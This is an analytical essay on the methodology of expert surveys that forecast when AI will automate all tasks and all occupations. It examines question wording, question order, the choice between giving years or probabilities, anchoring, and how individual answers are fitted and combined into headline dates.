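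One result does fit the explanation. The occupations date was latest in the 2022 round, which followed a pandemic and the invasion of Ukraine, while the tasks date hardly moved. But the 2016 and 2022 dates rest on only about 100 and 200 answers respectively, so the difference could be noise.

AI Impacts could easily test the assumption by adding the sentence about disruption to the all-occupations question for a random half of respondents and removing it from the all-tasks question for another random half. If few people had disruption in mind, neither date would change much.

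### Fifteen numbers before the last question

Respondents forecast the automation of five individual jobs before they answer the all-occupations question. In AI Impacts' *2016 ESPAI questions printout*, they give three numbers for each of four named jobs and three more for a job they expect to be among the last automated. AI Impacts (2022) kept this order in its next questionnaire.

A respondent has supplied 15 numbers before the last question, and her answers to it should be consistent with them. If she names "novelist" and gives it a 50% chance of being automated within 100 years, she can't give all occupations a 50% chance within 40 years without contradicting herself. A colleague with the same beliefs who is asked about all tasks doesn't have to look for the hardest case first. He may think of work in general and answer 40 years without noticing that this conflicts with what he believes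 about novelists.

If the wish to be consistent explains the gap, respondents who name a job they expect to be automated late should also give a late date for all occupations, and that date should be earlier when the all-occupations question comes first. ESPAI has always asked the questions in the same order, so existing answers can only be used to check the first prediction. Finding late answers to both questions would be weak evidence, because someone who is sceptical about AI will give late dates in any order.

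In 2016, the median wait for a 50% chance was 40 years for all tasks, 50 for AI researcher and 90 for all occupations, according to AI Impacts' figures for the fixed-probabilities format. Respondents estimated the date for AI researcher before they named a last job, so naming that job could account for at most 40 of the 50 years between the medians for all tasks and all occupations.

Asking respondents to name a last job may push the final date later, but something else also makes the dates for single occupations late. In the aggregate forecasts from 2016, among respondents who had been undergraduates in North America, about half of the gap between tasks and occupations already appeared in the date for AI researcher, which they gave before naming a last job. Among those who had studied in Asia, the whole gap appeared there. In 2023, even the date for surgeon, the second occupation in the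 grid, was later than the date for all tasks.

Respondents also don't seem to have made each answer later than the one before. In 2016 the median wait for the retail salesperson was shorter than for the surgeon, the job just before it in the grid. The median for all occupations was also ten years shorter than the median for the job respondents had just named, though a strong wish for consistency would produce the opposite.

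A survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh suggests that thinking about many occupations is not enough to produce a late date. In seven of its eight questions, people sorted 70 occupations as either at risk of automation within two decades or not at risk, according to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*. Walsh also asked about high-level machine intelligence, in wording that Grace and colleagues called almost identical to theirs in 2017. His median dates for a 50% chance were 2061 among AI experts and 2065 among roboticists, compared with 2057 in Grace and colleagues' survey. Sorting the occupations first may therefore have added a few years, but nowhere near 70 years. However, Walsh's respondents gave no dates for the occupations that a later answer could contradict, and they weren't asked which job would be last.

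To test how much the order matters, ESPAI could ask some respondents about all occupations before asking about the four jobs. It could also ask some of those who get the all-tasks question to first name a task they expect to be among the last automated and estimate when that will happen. If the date for all tasks then moved into the next century, respondents' search for a hardest case would explain most of the gap between the dates for tasks and occupations.

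### What particular cases do to a probability

Even without a wish to be consistent, thinking of examples can change how likely something seems. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler described how in their 1994 paper on support theory. They proposed that people judge a description of an event and not the event itself, and that each description has a certain strength of evidence, or support, in a person's mind. The judged probability of A rather than B is:

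P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Here s(A) and s(B) are the support for each description. Splitting a description into particular cases tends to increase its total support, because it reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked or makes them more vivid. In one of the paper's experiments, Stanford students put the chance that a random death was due to natural causes at 58% on average. Their average estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes added up to 73%.

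This can make automation seem more or less likely, depending on which side the examples support. Let A be "machines can do every occupation by 2043" and B be "at least one occupation still needs people in 2043". B could be true in many ways, since the remaining occupation could be surgeon, AI researcher, novelist or something else. A questionnaire that asks for a job that will be among the last to be automated prompts the respondent to think of one of these. That raises s(B), which lowers the judged probability of A and leads the respondent to give a later date. Support theory therefore predicts a gap in the same direction as the one observed.

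The prediction is uncertain, partly because the all-occupations question doesn't list the occupations that seem hardest to automate, so respondents have to recall them from earlier questions. Respondents also expect machines to be able to do the jobs of truck drivers and retail salespeople fairly soon, and they could take this as a sign that every occupation will follow. Finally, support theory describes how people judge probabilities, but half of the respondents gave years.

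The effect would also have to be unusually large. A change from 58% to 73% roughly doubles the odds, while a change from 30% to 2%, the medians for tasks and occupations at 20 years, divides them by 21. In the formula, support for a remaining human job would have to become 21 times as strong while support for full automation stayed the same. With the averages, 35% and 12%, it would have to become about four times as strong, which is more plausible but still a large effect for five examples.

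An experiment could separate this effect from the wish to be consistent. One group would read the names of several difficult jobs, and another would also estimate when each job will be automated. If reading the names is enough to make respondents predict a later date for full automation, the examples themselves are responsible. If that date changes only in the group that made estimates for each job, respondents are probably trying to avoid contradicting themselves.

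The 77-year gap in 2016 can't have arisen mainly because easy examples, such as folding laundry, made people's dates for all tasks too early. The questionnaire generally asked about all tasks before it asked about individual ones. Each person was given four tasks at random, so in any round that showed these tasks first, the effect could be tested by comparing the all-tasks dates of people who drew hard tasks with those of people who drew easy ones.

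### What people picture when they read "occupation"

The two definitions are close, but the word "occupation" may make respondents think of a person who comes to work, uses their hands, answers to a boss and takes the blame when something goes wrong, while "task" may suggest an exercise with a clear end. Most of ESPAI's own tasks are like this, such as transcribing speech or assembling a LEGO set from instructions.

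Physical work is the easiest of these differences to check, and it fits the answers poorly. If respondents thought of physical work only when they read about occupations, they should have given desk jobs early dates. But of the four named jobs, they gave the latest date to AI researcher, which is a desk job. None of the five largest groups of jobs that respondents named as among the last to be automated is a manual trade. In 2023 respondents also gave a shorter time for installing the electrical wiring in a new house (17 years) than for writing a machine learning paper (19 years).

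The idea that respondents were thinking of adoption explains the gap slightly better. "Full automation of labor" sounds like it describes an economy, and in 2017 Grace and colleagues themselves wrote that the question "emphasized consequences for employment". A respondent who read it that way would allow for laws, unions, customers' habits and the time it takes to replace equipment, which could easily add decades.

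But the same respondents gave early dates for some occupations. The 2023 chart of milestones ranks truck driver between two tasks that were each forecast to be 12 years away. Twelve years would be very fast for replacing the world's truck drivers, but is much more plausible for building a truck that doesn't need one. So respondents seem to have followed the instruction about feasibility when they considered truck drivers. They may have forgotten it by the time they reached the phrase "full automation of labor", but that wouldn't explain the late date for AI researchers, which they gave before they saw the phrase.

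Trust and responsibility are harder to assess. The instruction that excludes jury service doesn't mention a surgeon's liability or a manager's authority to dismiss people, and respondents could reasonably disagree about whether it covers them. Concerns like these might delay the automation of surgery, but they matter less for AI research, where mistakes are rarely fatal. A vaguer kind of responsibility, such as choosing a research direction and sticking with it for three years, would be more relevant to AI researchers.

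Comparing matched questions would isolate the effect of asking about an occupation instead of its tasks. Half of the respondents would estimate when machines will be able to do "the occupation of AI researcher", and the other half when they will be able to do "every task that an AI researcher does". Both questions would set the same standard of quality and cost, and nothing would come before either one. Any difference would have to come from what people think a job contains beyond its tasks. The same comparison for surgeons and truck drivers would show whether the difference is larger for jobs with more responsibility or more physical work.

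### How much is "every task"?

The gap could also come from the task question, if people read "every task" as "nearly every task" or "the usual sort of task". Respondents in 2023 gave 24 years for all tasks but 27 years for a single one, solving a famous open problem in mathematics such as a Millennium Prize problem. Both answers could be right, because a machine could outperform human workers at everything and still fail at a problem that no human can solve either. But they suggest that respondents didn't look for the hardest task when they thought about all tasks.

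Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019), in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, replaced "every" with percentages. In the summer of 2018 they approached people at three AI conferences and received 164 complete responses. They defined human tasks as all the different tasks that people currently do for pay, and noted that jobs consist of them. An AI system might do half of a lawyer's tasks, for example, without replacing the lawyer. Respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do a given share of these tasks at least as well as a typical human. Some questions allowed many specialized systems to share the work, while others required one broadly capable system.

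| Share of human tasks | Median years to a 50% chance, specialized systems | Median years to a 50% chance, one broad system |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | Not asked |
| 90% | 25 | 32.5 |
| 99% | 50 | 50 |

Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% of tasks doubled the predicted wait for specialized systems. The number of people whose answers the researchers counted as "never" also rose, from five at 50% of tasks to 15 at 99%. The respondents evidently expected the last few tasks to take up much of the time.

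ESPAI's respondents seem to have given those last tasks less weight. In the 2016 round, the median respondent in the same answer format gave 40 years until machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Two years later, the people Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed gave 50 years until machines could do 99% of tasks as well as a typical human, at any cost. Their date was later even though the goal was easier. The mix of people doesn't explain this, because more than a quarter of the complete answers in 2018 came from a conference on human-level AI, whose attendees expected every scenario sooner than the others did.

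The order of the questions might explain the difference, though. The 2018 survey asked about 50%, then 90%, then 99%, and respondents who had just answered 25 years for 90% may have felt that 99% should come much later. ESPAI's questions about jobs have the same problem, so the comparison can't show whether one group read "every" too loosely or the question order led the other group to give later dates.

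If many people do read "every task" as "nearly every task", the automation of all occupations could come much later. Suppose that each job consists of 30 different tasks and that the tasks machines can't do are scattered at random. When machines can do 90% of tasks, they can do all 30 tasks in only about 4% of jobs (0.9³⁰). At 99% of tasks, they can do about 74% of jobs, and the rest would still need a person for one or two tasks. A respondent who thinks of 99% when reading about tasks, and of the last remaining job when reading about occupations, can give very different dates without being inconsistent.

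Looser wordings about occupations draw earlier dates too. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025), a reposted report by Müller and Bostrom, covers a survey from 2012 and 2013. They asked about a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median date for a 50% chance was 2040, less than 30 years after the survey. Over 40% of the 170 respondents came from groups devoted to artificial general intelligence, which gave the earliest dates, and "as well as a typical human" is a lower standard than ESPAI's. Even so, the result suggests that a word like "profession" is unlikely to push dates into the next century by itself. The combination of "occupation" and "all" is a more likely explanation, because it leads people to look for the one job that will take longest to automate.

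A survey could test this by asking when machines will be able to do 90% of tasks, 99% of tasks or all tasks, or the same shares of occupations, with each respondent randomly assigned one version. If the dates for 90% of tasks and 90% of occupations were close but those for "all" were far apart, the gap would come from the final few per cent.

### Opinions formed on the spot

All of these explanations hold only if a few words can move an expert's forecast by decades. That is less surprising given that respondents answered quickly and few had thought a great deal about the subject. Someone without a settled view has to form one from whatever is at hand, including the wording of the question and the answers they have just given.

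Haste accounts for the dates' sensitivity to wording. On its own, it would scatter the dates and make them shift between rounds, as the occupations date does, but it wouldn't put occupations later than tasks in all three rounds. It could contribute to one of the other causes, for instance by making people less likely to notice that an occupation consists of tasks.

The published data would allow a rough check. If the 7.6% of respondents who had thought "a great deal" about the timing of human-level AI were spread evenly, about 130 of them answered the all-tasks question and about 59 the all-occupations question. A much smaller gap among these respondents would suggest that reflection removes it. However, people who think a lot about a subject may do so because they are worried about it, so these respondents may differ from the rest in other ways too. Grace and colleagues raise this problem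 for a similar question about the social effects of AI.

An experiment that asked the same people both questions would be more informative. Each person would answer one question, as they do now, then answer the other, and could then change both answers. Some might move the occupations date earlier because they consider a job only a bundle of tasks. Others might move the tasks date later because they had remembered some difficult tasks. People who left the two dates far apart could explain why, which would show whether they see two different events.

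### One question or two?

How to use the two dates depends on whether the task and occupation questions are equivalent. Adamczewski argues that they are, and that in principle both should produce the same forecast. On that view, the gap is a framing effect, and neither date deserves more trust than the other. Gruetzemacher and colleagues also describe the two 2016 questions as logically equivalent. Grace and colleagues are less sure. They don't know what causes the gap, and they call the relationship between tasks and occupations "debatable".

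There is a reasonable case for treating questions about occupations and questions about tasks as different. The answers about occupations are mostly consistent with each other: truck drivers come first, surgeons and AI researchers much later, and all occupations last. The answers about tasks also follow a plausible order, with short, well-defined tasks early and original mathematics late. The answers conflict mainly when the two lists are compared, as one would expect if respondents had one fairly stable idea of what it takes to replace a worker and another of what it takes to do the listed tasks.

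The definitions give this view little support, since "every task" has to include planning and coordination. The questions differ only if respondents understood "task" more narrowly than the survey team intended. In that case, the 2047 date is a forecast for something easier than the survey's definition, and the date for all occupations may be closer to what respondents believe about machines that need no people at all. But if the occupations date is late mainly because respondents were asked to name the hardest job they could think of, that date is the one that needs correcting.

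A single survey could do much to settle this by independently varying whether the question says "task" or "occupation", whether it includes the assumption about science, and whether respondents first name and date a hardest case. ESPAI collected 2,488 usable answers to its two questions in 2023. Split across the eight versions this design needs, that would give 311 answers per version, more than the 202 behind ESPAI's 2022 date for all occupations.

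## Does asking for a year draw a different answer from asking for a probability?

AI researchers predict that all tasks will be automated much sooner when they are asked for years than when they are asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, the forecast from respondents asked for years (the fixed-probabilities format) reached 50% after 17 years, in 2040. The forecast from those asked for probabilities (the fixed-years format) reached 50% after 34 years, in 2057.

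The two question formats should give consistent answers, because someone who expects the chance to reach 50% in 20 years should also put the chance within 20 years at 50%. Each randomly assigned group gave more than 800 usable answers, so different beliefs in the two groups can't explain why the estimated wait is twice as long in one format as in the other.

Answers in the two formats differ by 17 years, more than the 13 years by which the combined date for all tasks moved between 2022 and 2023. A survey that switched formats between rounds could therefore show a change of that size when opinions hadn't changed, or hide a real one. ESPAI used both formats in both rounds, so its change has another cause. Even the format that produced later dates in 2023 gave 34 years, which is shorter than the 37 years in the combined 2022 forecast.

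Comparisons with older surveys need to account for which question was asked. The surveys of AI timelines shortly before ESPAI asked for years, so Grace (2017), in *Some survey results!*, compared them only with the ESPAI respondents who also gave years. The median date in that half of the 2016 answers was 2057, while the older surveys had medians between 2035 and 2050. Using the pooled date of 2061 would have widened the gap, partly because half of the ESPAI respondents gave probabilities instead.

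### Single jobs and other surveys

Answers in the two formats can overlap very little, as they did for the job of retail salesperson. Among the 2023 respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance that machines could do the job by 2043 was 50%. Adamczewski found that 2043 was at the 85th percentile of the years the other group gave for a 50% chance, so a typical answer in one format would be unusually late in the other. The contrast is sharper for 2073. The median respondent who gave probabilities put the chance by that year at 90%, but at least 85% of those who gave years expected it to reach 90% sooner.

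The 2016 medians allow similar comparisons for other milestones where the two formats cover the same date. The next table uses figures from AI Impacts.

| Milestone | Years from 2016 | Chance, from people who supplied years | Chance, from people who supplied probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truck driver | 10 | 50% | 50% |
| Truck driver | 20 | 90% | 75% |
| Retail salesperson | 20 | 90% | 60% |
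| Surgeon | 50 | 90% | 50% |
| AI researcher | 50 | 50% | 10% |
| All tasks | 40 | 50% | 30% |
| All occupations | 50 | 10% | 3% |

For the job of AI researcher, the median respondent who supplied years expected even odds of automation after 50 years, while the median respondent who supplied probabilities put the chance by then at one in ten. Only about 50 people in each format answered the questions about jobs, so no single row is very reliable. But the people who supplied probabilities were more sceptical in every row except the first, where the formats agree.

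Grace and colleagues (2017) found that asking for a year drew different answers from asking for a probability in all their prediction questions and in their pilot studies. They had also seen the effect when they tried the questions on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for paid online work. So the effect isn't limited to AI researchers, or to people who feel strongly about the future of their own field.

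Asking for a year also drew earlier forecasts in a separate 2019 survey of authors from two leading machine learning conferences. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) analysed 289 forecasts of when machines will do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the typical paid worker. Respondents who supplied years gave waits about 43% shorter than those who supplied probabilities. The paper reports the reduction as 57%, but its statistical model predicts the logarithm of the wait, and the coefficient for the format is −0.570. That means the waits were e^(−0.570), or about 0.57, times as long.

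The standard error of the coefficient is 0.195, so the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from about 17% to 61%. Zhang and colleagues ask anyone who cites the result to mention that it would not remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of factors they tested. On its own, the result would be suggestive at best. But a similar model that Grace and colleagues fitted to the 2016 answers gives a coefficient of −0.341, which means a wait about 29% shorter, and ESPAI found the effect again in both later rounds. So many results in the same direction are unlikely to be due to chance.

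The format may affect whether opinion seems to have changed. Zhang and colleagues asked 49 of the original respondents the 2016 question about all tasks again, each in the same format as before. Among the 27 who gave years, the median wait for a 50% chance fell from 47 years to 40, but three years had passed, so the predicted date was nearly the same. Among the 22 who gave probabilities, the median chance of success within 40 years fell from 22% to 10%. The group asked for probabilities therefore seems to have become more sceptical, while the group asked for years does not. With so few people, the difference could be due to chance, but a survey using only one format would not have revealed it.

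### Wording and format together

The format effect adds to the much larger gap between tasks and occupations. The next table shows both, using the 2023 median answers that Adamczewski tabulates. Each cell gives how many years it takes for the median chance to reach 10% and then 50%.

| | All tasks | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| Respondents supply years | 5 and 20 | 40 and 70 |
| Respondents supply probabilities | 10 and 40 | 50 and more than 50 |

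The dates in the bottom row are the points at which the median probability reaches 50%. For example, the median respondent gave all tasks a 10% chance within 10 years and a 50% chance within 40. For all occupations, the median was only 10% at 50 years, the longest period the survey asked about, so the 50% date is after 2073.

In opposite corners of the table, the dates for a 10% chance are 45 years apart. People who gave years for all tasks typically reached a 10% chance in 2028, while those who gave probabilities for all occupations reached it in 2073. For 2043, the median chance was 50% in the first group and 2% in the second. All four groups in the table were random samples of the same population of researchers.

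The table also shows that the wording matters more than the format. At the 10% level, asking for probabilities instead of years adds five years for tasks and ten for occupations, while asking about occupations instead of tasks adds 35 or 40 years, depending on the format. For 2043, asking for probabilities lowers the chance for all tasks from 50% to 30%, which divides the odds by a little over two. Asking about occupations as well lowers the chance to 2%, which divides the odds by another 21.

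Grace printed a similar table for the 2016 round. The median chance reached 10% after 15 years in the table's earliest corner and was only 3% after 50 years in its latest.

### Why the formats might differ

ESPAI has never tested why the format matters, and Zhang and colleagues list this as a question for future research. Psychologists who study how people estimate numbers have described several habits that could explain the effect.

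Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen or started from. In a 1974 experiment, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel rigged to stop at either 10 or 65, then asked people what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65.

In the fixed-years format, anchoring on the printed periods of 10, 20 and 50 years could explain later dates for near milestones, but not for distant ones. A respondent who would otherwise have said that machines will probably do a retail salesperson's job within 12 years may spread her probabilities across the printed periods and reach 50% only at 20 years. If a respondent expects full automation of labor to take 150 years, the printed periods should pull his estimate earlier, towards 50 years, but people who saw them gave later dates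 for full automation too.

Anchoring on the starting point fits the whole pattern better. People asked for a year may count forward from today and stop at the first plausible date, which would be too early. People asked for a probability may move up from zero and stop at the first plausible number, which would be too low and so imply a later date. The two formats would then differ in the observed direction for both near and distant milestones.

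A range of possible answers can also suggest what is normal. In a 1985 German study, Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked people how much television they watched each day. Among those given a scale with most options below two and a half hours, 16% reported watching more than that, compared with 38% of those given a scale with most options above two and a half hours. Respondents apparently assumed that the middle of the scale represented the average person's habits.

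An ESPAI respondent may likewise take a list that runs to 50 years as a sign that this is a reasonable period to consider. The fixed-probabilities format instead implies that the chance will reach 90%, because it asks when this will happen, and a respondent who doubts it has to write "never" or something similar. The fixed-years question, which begins "How likely is it" in the AI Impacts questionnaire, makes doubt easier to express. This difference could explain why people who supply years give earlier dates even for automating all occupations, which many of them might otherwise have considered out of reach.

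The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues accidentally tested whether the periods offered in a question affect the answers. For narrow milestones, such as writing a bestselling novel, it offered periods of 1, 5 and 10 years, while the 2016 survey had offered 10, 20 and 50. If the range influences people's answers, the shorter periods should have produced earlier dates. The combined dates did move earlier for 13 of the 18 milestones that appeared in both surveys, by nearly 25 years for the novel. But language models had improved a great deal in those three years, so the dates might have moved anyway.

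Answers from people who took both surveys hint that the printed years contributed. Those who supplied years themselves, and so never saw the printed ones, gave slightly later dates for the milestones in 2019 than in 2016. However, the 2019 survey also asked when each milestone would be "achieved and made public", a stricter condition than feasibility, which could explain the later dates.

People also round their answers to convenient numbers. The 2023 medians for all tasks and all occupations are multiples of five, apart from the 2% for all occupations at 20 years. Rounding 17 years to 15 or 20 does little harm, but rounding a probability near 0% or 100% can matter more. A respondent who thinks something has a 3% chance may type 0%, and the curve fitted to her answers then understates how likely she thinks it is. The psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin have argued that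 people also use 50% to mean "I have no idea" rather than even odds.

Bunching can make a forecast later or earlier, depending on what the respondent actually believes. Typing 50% instead of 80% for the retail salesperson makes the forecast later, but typing 50% instead of 5% for all occupations makes it earlier. Extreme answers are common. At least half of the respondents gave all occupations a 0% chance within ten years, and more than a quarter gave the retail salesperson a 100% chance within 50. Grace and colleagues also saw more answers of 0% and 100% than they expected in a question about the causes of AI progress, and suspected that some people had misunderstood it. But bunching at 0% and 100% can't explain much of the effect for all tasks, where the medians were 10%, 30% and 50%.

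An experiment could separate these explanations by varying the printed periods. A third of the people who supply probabilities could see 5, 10 and 20 years, another third 10, 20 and 50, and the rest 25, 50 and 100. If longer periods led to later fitted dates, the periods would be influencing the answers. If the dates stayed the same, a better explanation would be that people start from zero and stop too soon.

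### Forty years for tasks, fifty for occupations

Because of the mistake in the 2016 questionnaire, the longest period is still 40 years for all tasks and 50 years for all occupations. If the printed years do influence people, this difference could distort comparisons between the two. A respondent who treats the last box as "the distant future" might type 50% whichever number it contained. His answers would then put even odds at 2063 for tasks and 2073 for occupations, even though he didn't hold different views about them.

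The mistake could therefore widen the gap between tasks and occupations by about a decade among people who give probabilities. It can't have created the gap, because people who give years don't see the printed periods, and their medians for a 50% chance still differ by 50 years between tasks and occupations.

The mismatch also complicates the analysis. Adamczewski points out that analysts can't pool the raw probabilities for tasks and occupations when the periods differ, so they have to fit curves first and accept the assumptions involved. Zhang and colleagues had to repeat the mismatch in their own survey. They kept the 40-year period for people they contacted again, so that the answers would be comparable with those from 2016, and used 50 years for new respondents.

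### Odds, percentages and votes

Answer formats used in other surveys can change the results even more. In the study by Karger and colleagues, college graduates who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Among those who saw example odds and answered "1 in X", the median was 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times smaller.

Both anchoring and bunching could have contributed. A 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning is a very low anchor. A person who wants to express 1 in 15 million as a percentage has to type 0.0000067%, while 1% already looks small. The study changed the examples and the form of the answer together, so this comparison doesn't show how much each contributed.

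Grace and colleagues think a similar effect could apply to AI researchers, though their experience with numbers may protect them somewhat. But they also report that the ESPAI respondents who had thought most about the dangers of AI gave higher estimates. If people overstate small risks because they aren't used to thinking about them, these respondents should have given lower ones.

This kind of effect would barely change the headline dates for automation. The aggregate forecast averages probabilities, so replacing one person's 1% with one in a million lowers that person's contribution by about one percentage point. The effect would matter much more for estimates of small probabilities, such as the chance that machines will be able to do every occupation within ten years. A median answer of 0% to that question might become 1 in 50 or 1 in 50,000 if respondents could answer in odds.

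In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, participants predict each other's opinions instead. The Forecasting Research Institute, which also published the study by Karger and colleagues, runs the panel to collect repeated forecasts from technical and other experts. One question describes slow, moderate and rapid progress in AI by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. No measurement could settle which scenario has come true, so panellists predict what percentage of the panel will, at the end of 2030, choose each one as the best match for reality. The institute can then score the forecasts against an actual vote.

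In November 2025 the institute first reported the answers as ordinary probabilities, with a 23% chance of rapid progress and a 28% chance of slow progress. Critics objected that the figures concerned which of three descriptions would fit best, which is a weaker claim than saying the events described would happen. They also objected that a predicted share of the vote is not a probability.

Suppose two panellists both answer 23% for rapid progress, to illustrate the second objection. The first thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that everyone will vote for the rapid scenario, and that otherwise nobody will. The second is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid. The first therefore gives the rapid scenario a 23% chance of winning the vote and the second gives it no chance, but nobody can recover these probabilities from their identical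 answers.

One of the report's authors at first defended the method, arguing that asking people to predict a group's later judgement draws on the wisdom of crowds and makes it possible to reward good forecasts. But by early December the institute had changed the text, though not the numbers. In the revised version, the average expert expects 23% of panellists to say that the rapid scenario matches best.

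Critics also disliked the choice of scenarios, because even the slow-progress one has AI handling about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person eight hours. The question had no option for anything less. The author replied that the phrase "best matching" also covers slower progress, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already arrived. But if people treat a range of options as a guide to what is normal, calling that scenario "slow" could have led some panellists to expect more progress.

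## How much does the headline date depend on how the answers are combined and reported?

Analysts can turn the same answers into headline dates that are decades apart. They have to fit a curve to each respondent's three answers, combine the curves and choose which result to report. Adamczewski varied each of these steps in his 2024 reanalysis of the 2023 ESPAI data. His rerun of the published method gave a 50% year of 2047 for tasks and 2110 for occupations. When he pooled the two questions with equal weight and used medians instead of means, the 50% year was 2073.

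| Method | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions pooled, median of more flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

### Curves that miss a point

Since a gamma curve usually can't pass through all three of a respondent's points, ESPAI's analysts choose the one that makes the sum of the squared errors as small as possible:

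(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Here p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the respondent's probabilities for t₁, t₂ and t₃ years from now, and F is the fitted curve.

When no gamma curve fits the three points well, this rule can produce one that passes through two of them but far from the third. In Adamczewski's examples, the missed point is always the 10% or the 90% answer. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, and the fitted curve gives 99.98%. The rule treats that as a small error because the two probabilities are only ten percentage points apart, even though the respondent's odds were 9 to 1 and the curve's are about 7,000 to 1.

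Adamczewski judged informally that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. He tried fitting with log loss instead, which penalises errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily, and this avoided the worst misses. He also fitted curves of his own design that pass through all three points. Neither change moved the combined forecast much. He doesn't fully understand why, though he points out that most of the original fits were acceptable. Averaging may be part of the reason, because if 15% of the curves were ten points too high in some year, the average would be only 1.5 points too high.

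### Mean or median

The published forecast uses the mean of respondents' probabilities for each year, while a median forecast uses the middle probability. Suppose three researchers forecast the automation of all occupations. The first expects it soon, the second in a few decades, and the third thinks it will never happen.

| Years from now | First | Second | Third | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
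| 10 | 40% | 2% | 0% | 14% | 2% |
| 20 | 60% | 10% | 0% | 23% | 10% |
| 40 | 75% | 50% | 0% | 42% | 50% |
| 60 | 85% | 65% | 0% | 50% | 65% |
| 100 | 95% | 90% | 0% | 62% | 90% |

The median reaches 50% after 40 years and the mean after 60, so a 2023 survey of these three people could report either 2063 or 2083. In the first two decades, the mean is higher than the median because the first researcher's optimism raises it, but later the third researcher's scepticism holds it down.

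Adamczewski found this crossover in the real answers about all tasks, all occupations and each of the four named jobs, including AI researcher. The crossover makes the median forecast look less uncertain. His pooled median takes 55 years to climb from 20% to 80%, while under the published method the same climb takes 79 years for tasks and almost 800 for occupations.

Neither average is clearly better. The median doesn't depend on how extreme the outer opinions are. If the first researcher became certain that machines would be ready next year, the median column wouldn't change, while the mean would reach 50% after 40 years instead of 60. But the median can be unstable when opinion splits into two camps, as it does for all occupations. If 51 people put the chance by 2090 at 3% and 49 put it at 97%, the median is 3%. If two people then move from the low camp to the high one, the median jumps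 to 97%, while the mean rises by only about two points.

Adamczewski chose the median for convenience and has "very low" confidence that it improves on the mean. The median's advantage is that analysts get the same curve whether they take the middle probability for each year or the middle year for each probability.

Adamczewski also considered taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives much more weight to very small and very large probabilities. For forecasts of 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds corresponds to 3.2%. If the lower forecast falls to 0.1%, the ordinary mean falls only to 5.05%, while the geometric mean falls to 1.0%. But a single answer of 0% would make the combined forecast 0%, and many respondents gave 0% or 100%. The method therefore works only if analysts first cap the extreme answers, and the result then depends heavily on the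 cap. Adamczewski found that the ordinary mean roughly matches the odds method when every probability below 10% is raised to 10% and every probability above 90% is lowered to 90%. He thinks this discards a lot, since the survey asks people when the chance will reach 10% and 90%.

### What "never" does to the date

Answers of "never" matter more to a mean than to a median. If a fifth of respondents thought a milestone would never arrive, the mean probability of arrival by any date could not exceed 80%, however certain everyone else was. In a median forecast, "never" has the same effect as "in a thousand years" if the dates of interest are in this century or the next.

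If a respondent answers "never" for only some probabilities, fitting a curve can erase that answer. Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance within 20 years and a 50% chance within 60, but answers "never" for 90%, which the ESPAI team records as 100 million years. No gamma curve can rise from 10% to 50% between 20 and 60 years and then take 100 million years to reach 90%. The curve with the smallest squared error runs through the first two points and gives about 98% within 200 years. The analysts therefore average in a nearly certain forecast for someone who doubted that the chance would ever reach 90%.

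A survey can avoid some of this by separating whether something will happen from when. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting contests, give one event a median probability of 80% and a median year of 2047. (The match with ESPAI's date for all tasks is a coincidence.) For the three invented researchers, such a report could state that two expect full automation at some point and that the average of those two reaches 50% after about 31 years, which would be a third date from the same three people.

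### One date for two questions

Adamczewski pooled the answers about tasks and occupations before combining them. The tasks question had more than twice as many answers, so he resampled the occupations answers to give both questions equal weight. Without the resampling, about 69% of the usable answers in the pool would have been about tasks, and the date would have been earlier.

The 2073 date reflects both pooling and the switch to medians, and the separate forecasts show roughly how much each contributed. The mean of the pooled answers is halfway between the curves for tasks and occupations. In 2051 the task curve is at a little over 50% and the occupation curve is at 20%, so the pooled mean is about 36%. In 2110 they are at 80% and 50%, so it is 65%. The pooled mean therefore reaches 50% around 2080 if it rises in a straight line, and somewhat earlier if it flattens over time, as such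 curves usually do. That is close to 2073, so pooling explains most of the move away from 2047. The switch to medians mattered more at the two ends. The pooled mean would pass 20% before 2047 and 80% after 2110, while the pooled median passes them in 2048 and 2103.

Adamczewski's case for pooling is that most people will remember only one figure. If the survey team publishes two, readers can pick whichever suits what they already believe. He adds that the team already pools answers from people asked for years with answers from people asked for probabilities, although the two formats give different dates. Anyone who objects to pooling in principle should want those results kept apart too.

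One objection to combining the answers is that the two questions may not mean the same thing to respondents. Grace and colleagues leave open whether people think of tasks and occupations as closely connected. If they don't, 2073 mixes some people's guesses about one event with other people's guesses about another, and is not a forecast of either. The comparison with the answer formats doesn't fully meet this objection, because both formats describe the milestone in the same words.

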